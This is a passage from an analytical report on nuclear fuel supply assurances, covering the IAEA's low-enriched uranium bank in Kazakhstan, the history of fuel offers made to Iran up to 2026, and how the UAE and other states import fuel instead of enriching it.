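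The state pays the full cost of replacing the uranium before the plant prepares the cylinders, so if the crisis that cut off its supply has also raised prices, it pays the higher price. Under the arrangement Rauf describes, the state takes ownership at Ulba and arranges transport to a fabricator. The IAEA uses the payment to restock. Its first purchase took more than a year from tender to final delivery, so the bank might still be partly empty when a second state needs uranium.

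### A worked example

Suppose a state has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and buys finished fuel from a single foreign company. The reactor needs 30 tonnes of new fuel every 18 months. A year before the next refuelling, the company's government bans all nuclear exports to the state after a diplomatic quarrel.

The state first has to try the other enrichment companies. If one of them has LEU to spare, the state has no claim on the bank. But suppose they have all sold everything they can produce before the refuelling date. The state then asks the IAEA for 30 tonnes, enough to fill about twenty cylinders.

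Rauf expected the whole stock to cost at least $130 million, including cylinders and delivery, so a third would cost about $43 million by his estimate. The state would pay more today because uranium and enrichment have become more expensive.

Checking the request and signing the contract might take two months. When the IAEA itself exports material from the bank, the host agreement requires it to give Kazakhstan a list of the goods at least 90 days beforehand. The journey may take another month. The cylinders would reach a fabricator about six months after the request, leaving six months before the refuelling.

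One withdrawal would keep the reactor running for 18 months, and the bank holds enough for three withdrawals, or four and a half years. The IAEA's estimate is lower, at three years of power for a large city. A state with two such reactors would use up the stock in just over two years. The first core of a new reactor would take all 90 tonnes.

### Where the request could fail

As at Angarsk, the government that imposed the ban might try to get the Board to take up a safeguards issue about the state. It would need the support of other members, and Harvey argues that a majority of the 35 could reject a spurious accusation. This would not protect a state with a real but minor problem, such as traces of uranium that inspectors cannot yet explain, because the criteria exclude a state with any issue before the Board.

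Fabrication could cause a longer delay. In the example, the company that stopped deliveries also made the fuel assemblies. Another fabricator might need years to design assemblies for the reactor and have them licensed.

Ulba-FA, a joint venture with China's CGN on the same site as the bank, makes fuel assemblies for Chinese reactors. In 2025 it produced 471 assemblies containing 214.7 tonnes of uranium, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Fuel Assemblies among the Country's Top-10 Export Commodities* (2026). At that rate it could turn the bank's whole stock into fuel in about five months, but only for reactors that can use its designs.

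The uranium also has to leave Kazakhstan through a neighbouring country. Under an agreement signed in June 2015, Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom must carry the agency's LEU across Russia promptly and without restrictions. Rosatom also sells fuel, so a state whose fuel supply Russia had cut off would depend on the same company to deliver the replacement.

The IAEA also has a transit agreement with China, which gives such a state another route for its LEU. Delivery would fail only if both Russia and China refused passage. Kazatomprom has shipped natural uranium west across the Caspian Sea, which avoids both countries, but the IAEA would need new agreements to send LEU that way.

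### Size, restocking and upkeep

The bank would make little difference to a large nuclear programme. Rauf compared its three reloads with the more than 380 that the market provided each year. An American official told Horner that the bank was aimed at countries whose programmes were "just starting out". Three reloads are substantial for a single reactor. A much larger stock would cost more and could distort the market, which the IAEA has promised not to do.

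The uranium also suits only ordinary power reactors, because the host agreement limits its enrichment to 4.95%. Some new reactor designs that companies are developing need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20%, which the bank does not hold.

Almost half of the cylinders contain uranium enriched in Russia. The IAEA already owns this uranium, which needs no further enrichment, so its Russian origin would matter only when the agency restocked. If Russia were refusing to export at that point, Kazatomprom might have no LEU to offer, and the agency would have to rely on Orano or another company whose customers were probably also looking for more.

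Upkeep is cheap because Kazakhstan bears most of the storage costs. According to Jawerth, the donors' money should cover the bank's expenses until 2036. If the LEU cost what Rauf expected, about $20 million remained after 2019, enough to spend little more than $1 million a year until then. The IAEA's expenses include periodically recertifying all sixty cylinders so that they remain fit for international transport.

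After 2036 the agency will need new donors, because the Board approved the bank on the basis that it would cost the regular budget nothing. If the bank still has no customers by then, raising new money may be harder than raising the first $150 million.

Rauf also criticised how the agency managed the money. In 2015 he wrote that the secretariat had not provided the detailed financial plan the Board had requested in 2010, and that donors had failed to insist on one. The agency has since bought the uranium and completed the stock, so the endless delay he feared did not happen. His complaint about disclosure was still reasonable, since most of the money came from taxpayers.

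### The bank in 2025 and 2026

The Ulba plant confirmed in August 2024 that no state had requested fuel since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). No request has become public since, so all 90 tonnes should still be in the bank.

In September 2025 three IAEA staff members and three outside experts reviewed safety and security at the bank. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that they concluded the plant had taken all necessary measures and recommended some further improvements. The plant was reporting on an inspection of itself, but the IAEA has a strong interest in finding faults because it owns the uranium.

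The host agreement entered into force on 31 January 2017 for ten years. It renews automatically for another ten unless either party gives notice a year ahead. The deadline for notice was the end of January 2026, and neither party is known to have given it. That September, a Kazakh official cited the bank at the IAEA's General Conference as part of his country's contribution to fuel security, according to Kemelova (2026), *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference*. Kazakhstan and the agency had also signed a plan for wider cooperation until 2036. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear* reported that Kazakhstan had been mentioned as a possible custodian of Iranian uranium.

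### Insurance, or a risk the market already covers

The bank's supporters would not consider its disuse a failure. An IAEA memorandum from 2010 described it as "designed to be used rarely". Like fire insurance, it can be worth having even if it is never used. A government that knows it could get three reloads in an emergency may feel safe enough to buy LEU abroad rather than enrich its own uranium. NTI's *IAEA Board Agrees to Create International Nuclear Fuel Bank*, a press release from the day of the vote, argued that the reserve would make a state's choice to rely on the market more secure.

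The net cost of this insurance is also lower than $150 million, because most of that sum bought uranium, which does not deteriorate and which the agency could sell if it ever closed the bank.

The other explanation is that commercial suppliers already cover nearly all of the risk. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused the largest political upheaval in the fuel market since the bank opened. Ukraine gave up Russian fuel and other buyers looked for new suppliers, yet none of them needed the bank. This is good evidence that the market can absorb a shock, but weaker evidence about the bank, because buyers who could find another seller did not qualify for its uranium.

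The disputes of the 1970s are a better test, since they inspired the demand for fuel assurances. None of the countries affected would clearly have qualified for help from today's bank. India would have failed the safeguards condition when the United States held up fuel for Tarapur. Canada's embargo on Japan and the Euratom countries stopped natural rather than enriched uranium, and those countries had large stocks. Yugoslavia had the right safeguards during the dispute over Krško, but the power station was still under construction and had no fuel supply to disrupt.

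The criteria explain much of this. To qualify, a state must be in good standing with the inspectors and unable to buy LEU from anyone. Most states that meet the first condition can find a willing seller, and a state that every seller refuses for political reasons will often have a safeguards issue before the Board. The main exception is a general shortage, when companies cannot supply a new customer even if their governments allow it.

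The market explanation therefore accounts better for the bank's lack of customers. The bank may still reassure a small, law-abiding state that fears losing several suppliers at once, and it costs little to keep. But the bank gives such a state only a few years of fuel, and Harvey points out that it does nothing to restrain a government that wants enrichment for prestige or the ability to make a bomb.

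## Fuel offers to Iran, 1974 to 2026

No state has received more offers of fuel in return for giving up enrichment than Iran, and it has never accepted one that would have permanently ended enrichment on its soil. American officials say the refusals show that Iran wants to be able to make a bomb. Iranian officials reply that foreign suppliers have let them down before, starting with a plant in France that Iran helped to pay for.

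### Eurodif and the Tehran Research Reactor

In March 1974 the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, announced a plan for 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power. Iran lent France $1 billion towards the Eurodif enrichment plant at Tricastin, and in 1975 it acquired an indirect 10% stake that entitled it to a tenth of the output. The plant was designed to produce about 10.8 million SWU a year, so Iran's share could have fuelled nearly eight large reactors. Iran had a share of the output but no access to the technology, the kind of arrangement that other governments would later urge on the shah's successors.

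After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped paying Eurodif and asked for its loan back. When it later wanted enriched uranium, France refused to deliver any. The two governments settled in 1991. France repaid about $1.6 billion in all, and Iran kept its shares but had no claim to the uranium.

Iranian officials still cite Eurodif as a broken contract, but their case is weaker than they suggest because Iran withdrew from the arrangement first. The dispute did show, however, that part-ownership of a foreign plant is of little use to a state that has fallen out with the host government.

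Iran had a stronger grievance over the Tehran Research Reactor, a small reactor that makes medical isotopes. It started up in 1967 on American fuel enriched to about 90%, according to *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026), an Arms Control Association analysis. The United States had supplied the fuel through the IAEA but sent no more after the revolution, and the agency had none of its own to offer. Argentina eventually converted the reactor to uranium enriched to just under 20% and delivered about 115 kg of it in 1993. Iran therefore went more than a decade without a new fuel supplier for a reactor under international safeguards.

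### Russian fuel for Bushehr

A West German company began building Iran's first nuclear power station at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf, in 1975. The company left after the revolution, and Iraq bombed the unfinished reactors during its war with Iran in the 1980s. In January 1995, Russia agreed to complete one of them.

The United States objected to the project for years, partly because the spent fuel would contain plutonium. In February 2005 Russia and Iran agreed that Russia would supply the fuel and take it back after use, which addressed concerns about both enrichment and plutonium.

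Russia delivered the first fuel late. In 2007 it blamed missed payments, which Iran denied, and many observers suspected that Moscow was pressing Iran over enrichment. Deliveries, totalling about 82 tonnes, began that December. President George W. Bush welcomed them and said that Iran now had no need to learn to enrich. Iran replied that it would keep enriching uranium for another power station, planned at Darkhovin, which is still unfinished.

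Russia did not ask Iran to stop enriching in return for the Bushehr fuel, so the contract did not test Iran in the same way as the later offers. But it gave Iran's only power reactor a fuel supplier, and Iran continued to enrich even though this removed the most obvious civilian use for its centrifuges.

### The offers of 2005 to 2008

After the discovery of the Natanz plant, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany in late 2003 to suspend enrichment while they negotiated. The European governments wanted the suspension to become permanent. In March 2005 Iran proposed to keep several thousand centrifuges and turn the enriched uranium straight into fuel, which would make it harder to enrich further. The Europeans made an offer in August, and three more offers followed.

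| Offer | What Iran would receive | What it would give up | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and Germany, August 2005 | Assured foreign fuel and help with power reactors | All fuel production, subject to later review | Rejected it within days and restarted uranium conversion |
| Russia, late 2005 | A share in a joint enrichment company in Russia | Enrichment at home | Wanted to keep some enrichment in Iran; talks lapsed in March 2006 |
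| Six powers, June 2006 | Reactors, a stake in a Russian plant and a fuel reserve | Enrichment, from before the talks until confidence returned | Offered talks but no prior suspension |
| Six powers, June 2008 | Much the same, with legally binding fuel guarantees | The same | Proposed joint enrichment plants, including one in Iran |

In 2006 the six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) offered a reserve of up to five years' fuel, for Iran alone and under IAEA supervision. This offer came closest to solving the problem of a cut-off. Five years' fuel for one large reactor would be about 100 tonnes of LEU, more than the IAEA now keeps in Kazakhstan for all its members.

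Iran objected mainly to the condition that it suspend enrichment. It described the European proposal as "absurdly short on offers" and argued that two years of suspension had brought it nothing. It also considered enrichment a right under Article IV of the NPT. The six powers answered that a state which had hidden its enrichment programme for eighteen years could not expect others to trust it with one. In July 2006 the Security Council made suspension a legal obligation, and in December it imposed sanctions. From then on Iran could not accept the offer without appearing to give in to the Council.

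### The fuel swap of 2009

In June 2009 Iran told the IAEA that the Tehran reactor would soon run out of the Argentine fuel and asked for help buying more. The American government saw a chance to get most of Iran's LEU out of the country without first settling the dispute over enrichment.

Iran then had about 1,500 kg of LEU, enriched to around 3.5%, slightly more than the starting material needed for one bomb. Under the plan ElBaradei drafted after talks in Vienna that October, Iran would ship 1,200 kg to Russia before the end of the year. Russia would enrich it to just under 20%, and France would make it into about 120 kg of reactor fuel. Iran would receive the fuel roughly a year after giving up the LEU. Davenport puts the reactor's consumption at 5 to 7 kg a year, so the fuel would have lasted at least seventeen years.

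Iran's negotiators accepted the idea in principle, but politicians at home, including opponents of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, attacked it. Iran then asked to hand over its LEU in batches, on its own territory, and only as the finished fuel arrived. The Vienna draft required Iran to give up its uranium first, so Iran could lose it and receive nothing if France or Russia backed out. Iran's proposal would have let it keep enough LEU for a bomb, if enriched further, and continue adding to it while the other governments made the fuel.

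The talks failed, and in February 2010 Iran began to enrich uranium to nearly 20% itself, saying it needed the fuel. Brazil and Turkey then tried to revive the swap, and in the Tehran Declaration of 17 May 2010 they agreed with Iran to divide the risk differently.

| | Vienna draft, October 2009 | Tehran Declaration, May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| LEU leaving Iran | 1,200 kg in one shipment | 1,200 kg in one shipment |
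| Destination | Russia, for further enrichment | Turkey, for storage under IAEA supervision |
| Fuel for Iran | About 120 kg, roughly a year later | 120 kg within a year |
| If the fuel did not come | Iran had already parted with its LEU | Turkey would return the LEU |
| Share of Iran's LEU stock at the time | About three-quarters | About half |

Iran had now accepted the single shipment it had refused in the autumn. But its stock had grown to about 2,400 kg, so it would still have had enough for a bomb after sending 1,200 kg abroad. The declaration also left Iran free to keep enriching to 20%, although the swap would have removed its stated reason for doing so. The United States announced the next day that the main powers had agreed on new sanctions, and the Security Council adopted them on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

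American officials concluded that Iran had made the offer to escape sanctions. Brazil and Turkey felt badly treated, because in April President Barack Obama had written to Brazil's president that a transfer of 1,200 kg would build confidence. Both complaints have some merit. Transferring 1,200 kg would no longer have served its original purpose, but the American government had still supported that amount a month earlier.

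In September 2011 Ahmadinejad said Iran would stop enriching to 20% if it could buy the fuel. Nobody took up the offer, and in February 2012 Iran loaded the reactor with its first domestically made fuel.

### Limited enrichment under the 2015 deal

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, concluded with Iran in July 2015, the six powers gave up the demand for zero enrichment. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep up to 300 kg of UF6 at that level. It had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, but for ten years it could enrich with no more than 5,060, all of its oldest type. It also agreed not to enrich at Fordow, an underground site whose existence it had admitted only in September 2009, and it accepted closer inspection. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions.

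Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of LEU to Russia in December 2015 and received natural uranium in exchange, some of it from Kazakhstan. It had refused to give up a much smaller amount in 2009, when the countries negotiating with it had not yet accepted that it would continue enriching uranium.

The permitted plant could not have fuelled a power station. Each centrifuge could do a little under 1 SWU a year, for a total of perhaps 4,500, while a large reactor's yearly fuel takes about 137,000. In 2014 Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said that the country would eventually need 190,000 SWU. The negotiators settled on a plant that preserved the principle of Iranian enrichment but would need about a year to produce the HEU for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

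President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran stayed within them for another year before starting to exceed them. In May 2020 the United States also ended the sanctions waiver that had allowed foreign companies to supply the Tehran Research Reactor with fuel, the second time American policy had put that reactor's supply at risk. Iran resumed enrichment to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April.

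### A regional consortium and the strikes of June 2025

Iran and the United States began new talks in April 2025, with Oman mediating. One idea was a regional consortium in which Iran would make fuel with neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and each partner would have a claim on the product.

Iran and the United States disagreed about where to put the centrifuges. Iran would accept a consortium on its own territory, as it had proposed in 2005 and 2008. According to press reports, an American proposal at the end of May would have let Iran enrich uranium to a low level while the partners built a plant elsewhere. Trump then said publicly that he would not allow any enrichment. On 4 June Khamenei rejected the proposal, recalling the dispute over the Tehran reactor and arguing that power stations would be useless if Iran had to ask the United States for fuel.

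The two sides had planned another meeting for 15 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the day after the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites.

According to IAEA figures, which Davenport reproduces, Iran had 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to up to 5%, 184 kg enriched to up to 20% and 441 kg enriched to up to 60% on the day of the first attack. The 441 kg contained enough uranium-235 for about ten and a half significant quantities. Diluted to 4.5% with natural uranium, it would make only about 7 tonnes of reactor fuel.

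### The free fuel offer of February 2026

Trump's special envoy, Steve Witkoff, and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, held three rounds of talks with Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in February 2026. In the last round, in Geneva on 26 February, they offered Iran free fuel. According to The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026), American officials described the offer as a test of whether Iran's programme was peaceful. They reasoned that if Iran wanted only medicines and electricity, it could take the fuel and close its enrichment plants. Witkoff said the Iranians called the offer "an assault on our dignity".

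American officials gave different accounts of what Iran had to give up. Witkoff told Fox News that the United States had proposed ten years without enrichment and would pay for the fuel, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said that Iran would have received sanctions relief, fuel and a joint civil programme with American investment in return for permanently dismantling its enrichment facilities, Iran International reported. Six days before the Geneva meeting, Araghchi had said that the Americans had not asked for zero enrichment, according to Reuters' *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says* (2026).

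Iran had offered its own proposal to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it to fuel research reactors, according to officials who described the plan to the Arms Control Association. They said Iran would not stockpile enriched gas and would accept broad IAEA oversight. Araghchi later said Iran had also offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60%.

The size of the proposed plant gave the Americans reason to worry. Iran wanted to enrich to 20% with up to thirty cascades of its IR-6 centrifuge. At around 170 machines per cascade and 5 SWU per machine, the plant could provide about 25,000 SWU a year. Fuelling the Tehran reactor takes about 290 SWU a year. Iran justified the rest by citing plans for more research reactors, but Davenport notes that it has often announced reactors and not built them. A plant of that size could make enough HEU for about four bombs a year, starting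 from natural uranium.

Davenport agrees that the proposal was not restrictive enough, but treats it as an opening bid. She faults Witkoff for reading so much into Iran's refusal of the fuel. Trump had left the 2015 deal and joined an attack on Iran during negotiations, so his promise to supply fuel had little credibility in Tehran. Witkoff also seems to have had no plan for delivery. Davenport notes that American fuel would require a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block. Supply through the IAEA might have avoided that requirement, but the United States would still have had to issue an export licence. Makers of fuel for reactors built in Iran would also have had to settle liability for accidents.

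Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after the Geneva meeting and two days before the date set for technical talks.

### The argument over the stockpile

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, and the two presidents signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. Its text, as read to reporters and published in Axios' *READ* (2026), left enrichment to a final agreement. The parties would also agree on what to do with the enriched uranium, which would at a minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. This moved the dispute from whether Iran could keep HEU to whether the diluted uranium could stay in the country. According to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Trump appeared to want it shipped out. He also suggested he would accept a fifteen-year suspension of enrichment, while Iran wanted a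 shorter one.

That month RFE/RL reported on Kazakhstan as a possible custodian, and *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* (Davenport, 2026) suggested that Iran could send diluted uranium to the IAEA's fuel bank there. Once diluted, Iran's 60% enriched uranium would fill about five of the bank's standard cylinders. Iran would have to sell it to the agency or donate it, as Article IX invited members to do in 1957. If Iran wanted to keep ownership, it would need a separate custody agreement with Kazakhstan or the agency.

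Fighting resumed about two weeks after the signing, and the sixty days for negotiations passed without a final deal. In June US Vice President JD Vance said a final deal would bar enrichment, according to Iran International (2026). In October he asked for a "meaningful" reduction in capacity. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) could not establish whether he had dropped the earlier demand or was describing a first step.

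Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said in September that US negotiators had offered to sell Iran uranium on terms like those of the United Arab Emirates, which has agreed not to enrich. He said Iran had refused. His remarks appear in the Dominican Republic Post's *Mike Waltz* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. Witkoff had spoken of free fuel, so Waltz may have meant a different offer or described the same one loosely.

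Iran's position on the stockpile hardened. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in November that Iran "will not remove a single atom" of enriched material and that it had told Russia so, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the 60% uranium but also ruled out sending it abroad. He asked what use an agreement was if the other side broke it two months later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported. By then the United States was demanding written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock and not resume enrichment.

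Inspectors cannot say how much of the uranium survived or where all of it is. On 13 November the IAEA asked for urgent access to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran is believed to store its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, because vehicles had been moving regularly around the entrance. It also asked for design information on an enrichment plant in the same complex. Iran had declared that plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran told the agency it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat.

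Trump had said the day before the IAEA's report that the United States did not need a deal, and had told Vance to focus on domestic matters. At the start of December, the United States and Iran had no agreement on enrichment, fuel or the stockpile.

### What Iran's refusals can prove

Most of these offers required Iran to give up enrichment, so a government that wanted a bomb and one that only distrusted its suppliers would both have refused them. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of Iran's intentions, and its behaviour between offers is more informative.

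The best evidence for the American view is the mismatch between Iran's enrichment and its reactors. If Iran had diluted everything in the three stocks it held in June 2025 to reactor level, it would have had about 14 tonnes, less than one yearly reload for a large power station. Russia was already fuelling Iran's only such station, and no Iranian reactor ran on uranium enriched to 60%. Iran also built Natanz and Fordow in secret and ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to both American intelligence and the IAEA. The United States had pressed other countries not to sell Iran nuclear technology, so distrust of suppliers can explain some of the secrecy, but not the work on a weapon.

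Iran's defenders can point to the concessions it made or offered when it was allowed to keep some enrichment. It agreed in 2010 to send LEU abroad in a single shipment, offered in 2011 to stop enriching uranium to 20%, and sent away nearly all its LEU in 2015. It started enriching to 60% only after the United States had left the agreement that capped enrichment at 3.67%. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that his inspectors saw no structured weapons programme, and American intelligence had found no decision to build a bomb.

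Iran most likely enriched uranium to keep the ability to make a bomb later, and for the status and bargaining power that came with enrichment. Free fuel could not replace any of these. Iran had grievances over Eurodif and the Tehran reactor, but fuel for power stations was not its main reason for enriching. It was also unlikely to be racing for a bomb, because it was willing to bargain over how much uranium it enriched and to what level.

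The refusal of February 2026 adds almost nothing to this evidence, because by then Iran had good reason to doubt any American promise, whatever it wanted the centrifuges for. Ahmadinejad's 2011 offer would have been a better test. The other governments could have sold Iran finished fuel for the Tehran reactor and watched whether it stopped enriching to 20%. Finished fuel is awkward to use for a bomb, because Iran would have had to convert it back into gas before enriching it further. The sellers would have risked easing sanctions pressure and appearing to accept Iran's enrichment to lower levels, but they would have learned whether a secure supply could change at least one part of the programme.

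## The United Arab Emirates and other states that buy fuel instead of enriching, 2008 to today

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted the condition that Iran refused, giving up enrichment and reprocessing in a binding agreement before it had a reactor. A nuclear power station running on imported fuel now supplies up to a quarter of its electricity. American officials hoped other governments would copy the arrangement, but almost none have.

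### The promise of 2008 and the ban of 2009

The UAE cabinet approved a policy paper on nuclear energy in March 2008. The paper forecast that demand for electricity would more than double by 2020. In it, the UAE renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing "in favour of long-term arrangements for the external supply of nuclear fuel", as quoted in Emirates 24/7's *Nuclear white paper released*.

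The United States and the UAE signed a 123 agreement on 15 January 2009, days before President George W. Bush left office. They then reopened the text, mainly to turn the promise into a legal obligation, and signed again on 21 May. The agreement entered into force that December, and its final version appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009).

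Article 7 of the nuclear cooperation agreement between the UAE and the United States forbids the UAE to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, or to have plants for either. If the UAE breaks the ban, the United States can stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The agreement runs for thirty years, but the ban continues as long as usable material or equipment supplied under the agreement remains in the country. Since the UAE's reactors contain American components, the ban could last for the life of the reactors.

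The United States makes a weaker promise in return, that it "shall endeavor" to take whatever steps are necessary and feasible to keep the UAE supplied with fuel. The wording is much the same as in the six-supplier plan of 2006. The two governments must also take the UAE's renunciation into account when they decide how much American fuel it may hold, so the UAE can use the renunciation to argue for a larger stock. The UAE may send spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, but it needs further American consent to bring back any plutonium.

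A clause modelled on a 1981 agreement with Egypt requires the UAE's terms to be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If another such state gets better terms, the UAE can ask for details and for talks on amending the agreement. The clause doesn't automatically release the UAE from its renunciation, because any amendment needs American consent. The UAE also wrote the renunciation into its own nuclear law in 2009 and would have to change that law too.

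### How Barakah gets its fuel

In December 2009 the UAE chose a consortium led by the South Korean utility KEPCO to build four 1,400-megawatt reactors at Barakah, on the coast of Abu Dhabi. The first started up in 2020 and the last entered commercial operation in 2024. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes of LEU a year, so the four at Barakah need about 112 tonnes. The IAEA's whole reserve in Kazakhstan would supply the plant for less than ten months.

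The plant's owner, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), instead relies on overlapping contracts. It signed the first six in 2012, worth an estimated $3 billion in total, according to ENEC's *Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation Awards Nuclear Fuel Supply Contracts* (2012).

| Supplier in 2012 | Natural uranium | Conversion | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenex (Russia) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
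| Areva, now Orano (France) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Urenco (Britain, Germany, Netherlands) | | | Yes |
| ConverDyn (United States) | | Yes | |
| Rio Tinto (Britain) | Yes | | |
| Uranium One (Canada) | Yes | | |

The list of suppliers is less diverse than it looks, because Tenex was a Rosatom company and Rosatom also controlled Uranium One. Tenex was to supply about half of the enriched uranium under a fifteen-year contract, according to World Nuclear News' *Bilateral secures UAE fuel supply*. Areva's contract ran for eight years.

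The contracts were meant to cover the plant's first fifteen years, with enough fuel for up to 450 million megawatt-hours. At full output, the four reactors produce about 40 million a year, so the fuel would last roughly eleven years. ENEC planned to return to the market to buy the rest, and in 2023 it signed a contract with Kazatomprom on confidential terms.

Buying from several companies also protected ENEC from changes that had nothing to do with politics. ConverDyn's only conversion plant stood idle from 2017 to 2023 because prices were too low, and Rio Tinto has stopped mining uranium.

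Fabrication was the weak point for years because one South Korean company, KEPCO Nuclear Fuel, made all the fuel assemblies. In July 2025 ENEC signed an agreement with Framatome, which will make assemblies in Richland, Washington. Framatome has since produced the first assemblies for testing at Barakah, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome makes first nuclear fuel assemblies for Barakah*. With a second fabricator, a dispute with South Korea need not stop the plant, although fuel from Richland needs an American export licence.

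ENEC has also kept its first fabricator, KEPCO Nuclear Fuel. The company made the fuel for the first twelve operating cycles (the periods between refuellings) and will supply fuel for six more, World Nuclear News reported on 1 December in *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah* (2026).

The fuel already in the reactors provides some reserve. Each reactor refuels about every eighteen months, so if supply were interrupted just after a refuelling, ENEC would have more than a year to find another supplier.

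### Thirty-one states with reactors, four main sellers

At the end of 2025, 31 states had operating power reactors, and about twenty of them had no enrichment plant of any kind. Relying on foreign enrichment is therefore normal, and the UAE is unusual only because it promised never to enrich uranium itself.

Large commercial enrichment plants operate in Russia, China, France, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Japan and Brazil have much smaller plants that do not meet their domestic needs. In the early 2020s the four main enrichment companies could together perform a little over 61 million separative work units (SWU) a year.

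| Company | Capacity, million SWU a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | 27 | 44% |
| Urenco | 18 | 29% |
| CNNC | 9 | 15% |
| Orano | 7.5 | 12% |

A handful of governments control most of the supply. The American company Centrus, which was promoting a rival plant, describes all this capacity as the property of Russian, Chinese and European state-owned corporations in World Nuclear News' *Centrus awarded Korean contract for enriched uranium*. That slightly overstates the case, since two German utilities own a third of Urenco.

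Those governments have rarely cut off a power station's fuel for political reasons. Besides Tarapur, the clearest case is South Africa, which had sent uranium to the United States to be enriched for its Koeberg power station. The United States refused to deliver the enriched uranium because South Africa was outside the NPT and would not accept safeguards on all its plants. South Africa bought enriched uranium in Europe instead, and Koeberg started up in 1984. South Africa also built its own enrichment plant to fuel the station, so the cut-off strengthened the case for national enrichment.

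A treaty member in good standing, like the UAE, has much less to fear from a single supplier than India or South Africa had, but it is more exposed to a quarrel between suppliers.

### The break with Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments wanted to stop paying Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. But Russia did roughly a quarter of the enrichment for American reactors in 2023 and more than a third of the enrichment for the European Union's. Cutting off Russian supply at once would have left some utilities short of fuel.

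The United States therefore allowed exceptions when it banned imports of Russian LEU. The ban, enacted in May 2024, took effect that August. The Department of Energy could grant waivers to buyers that had no workable alternative, or when imports served the national interest. The waivers could cover up to 477 tonnes in 2024, enough for about 24 yearly reloads, and slightly less in each later year. They must end by 1 January 2028.

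Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting exports of enriched uranium to the United States. Its authorities could still license individual shipments, and some continued. American buyers now needed permission from both governments, which made Russian deliveries less reliable even before the American waivers expired. The spot price of enrichment more than tripled between early 2022 and the end of 2024.

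Western companies are slowly adding enrichment capacity. Urenco is enlarging plants in Europe and the United States, and Orano is extending its plant in France. In January 2026 the American government awarded three companies $2.7 billion to expand domestic enrichment.

Some of the planned plants still depend on financing or unproven demand. South Korea's nuclear utility has agreed to buy ten years of enrichment from Centrus, but only if Centrus can fund the new capacity. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cameco agreed to buy the entire output of a planned laser enrichment plant in Kentucky, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco in offtake agreement for US laser enrichment plant* (2026). Cameco owns nearly half of the company planning the plant, so its order is weak evidence of demand from other customers.

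Russia was the only seller of some fuels. Until Westinghouse delivered its first assemblies to Ukraine in September 2023, nobody else was supplying them for the smaller type of Soviet-designed reactor in use in Czechia, Finland, Hungary, Slovakia and Ukraine. Russia was also the only commercial source of uranium enriched to between 5 and 20%, which several new reactor designs need. The American developer TerraPower delayed its first reactor by at least two years for lack of it. Centrus expects to begin delivering such fuel to another developer, Antares, by the end of the decade, according to World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026).

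No power reactor is known to have shut down for lack of enriched uranium since 2022. Ukraine, which had the most reason to worry, found Western sellers but needed help to pay them. In June 2026 Britain agreed to guarantee a £210 million loan for two years of supplies, according to World Nuclear News' *UK to guarantee enriched uranium supplies to Ukraine* (2026). The IAEA's bank could not have solved this problem, because its customers must pay in full before they receive any uranium.

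The UAE has not joined the sanctions on Russia, so it can keep buying from Tenex. But its fifteen-year contract should end around 2029, when Western utilities will be competing for the remaining non-Russian supply. The American import ban probably makes it hard to send Russian-enriched uranium to Framatome's plant in Richland, so ENEC may need more Western enrichment to make full use of its second fabricator.

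### Why few states accepted the same ban

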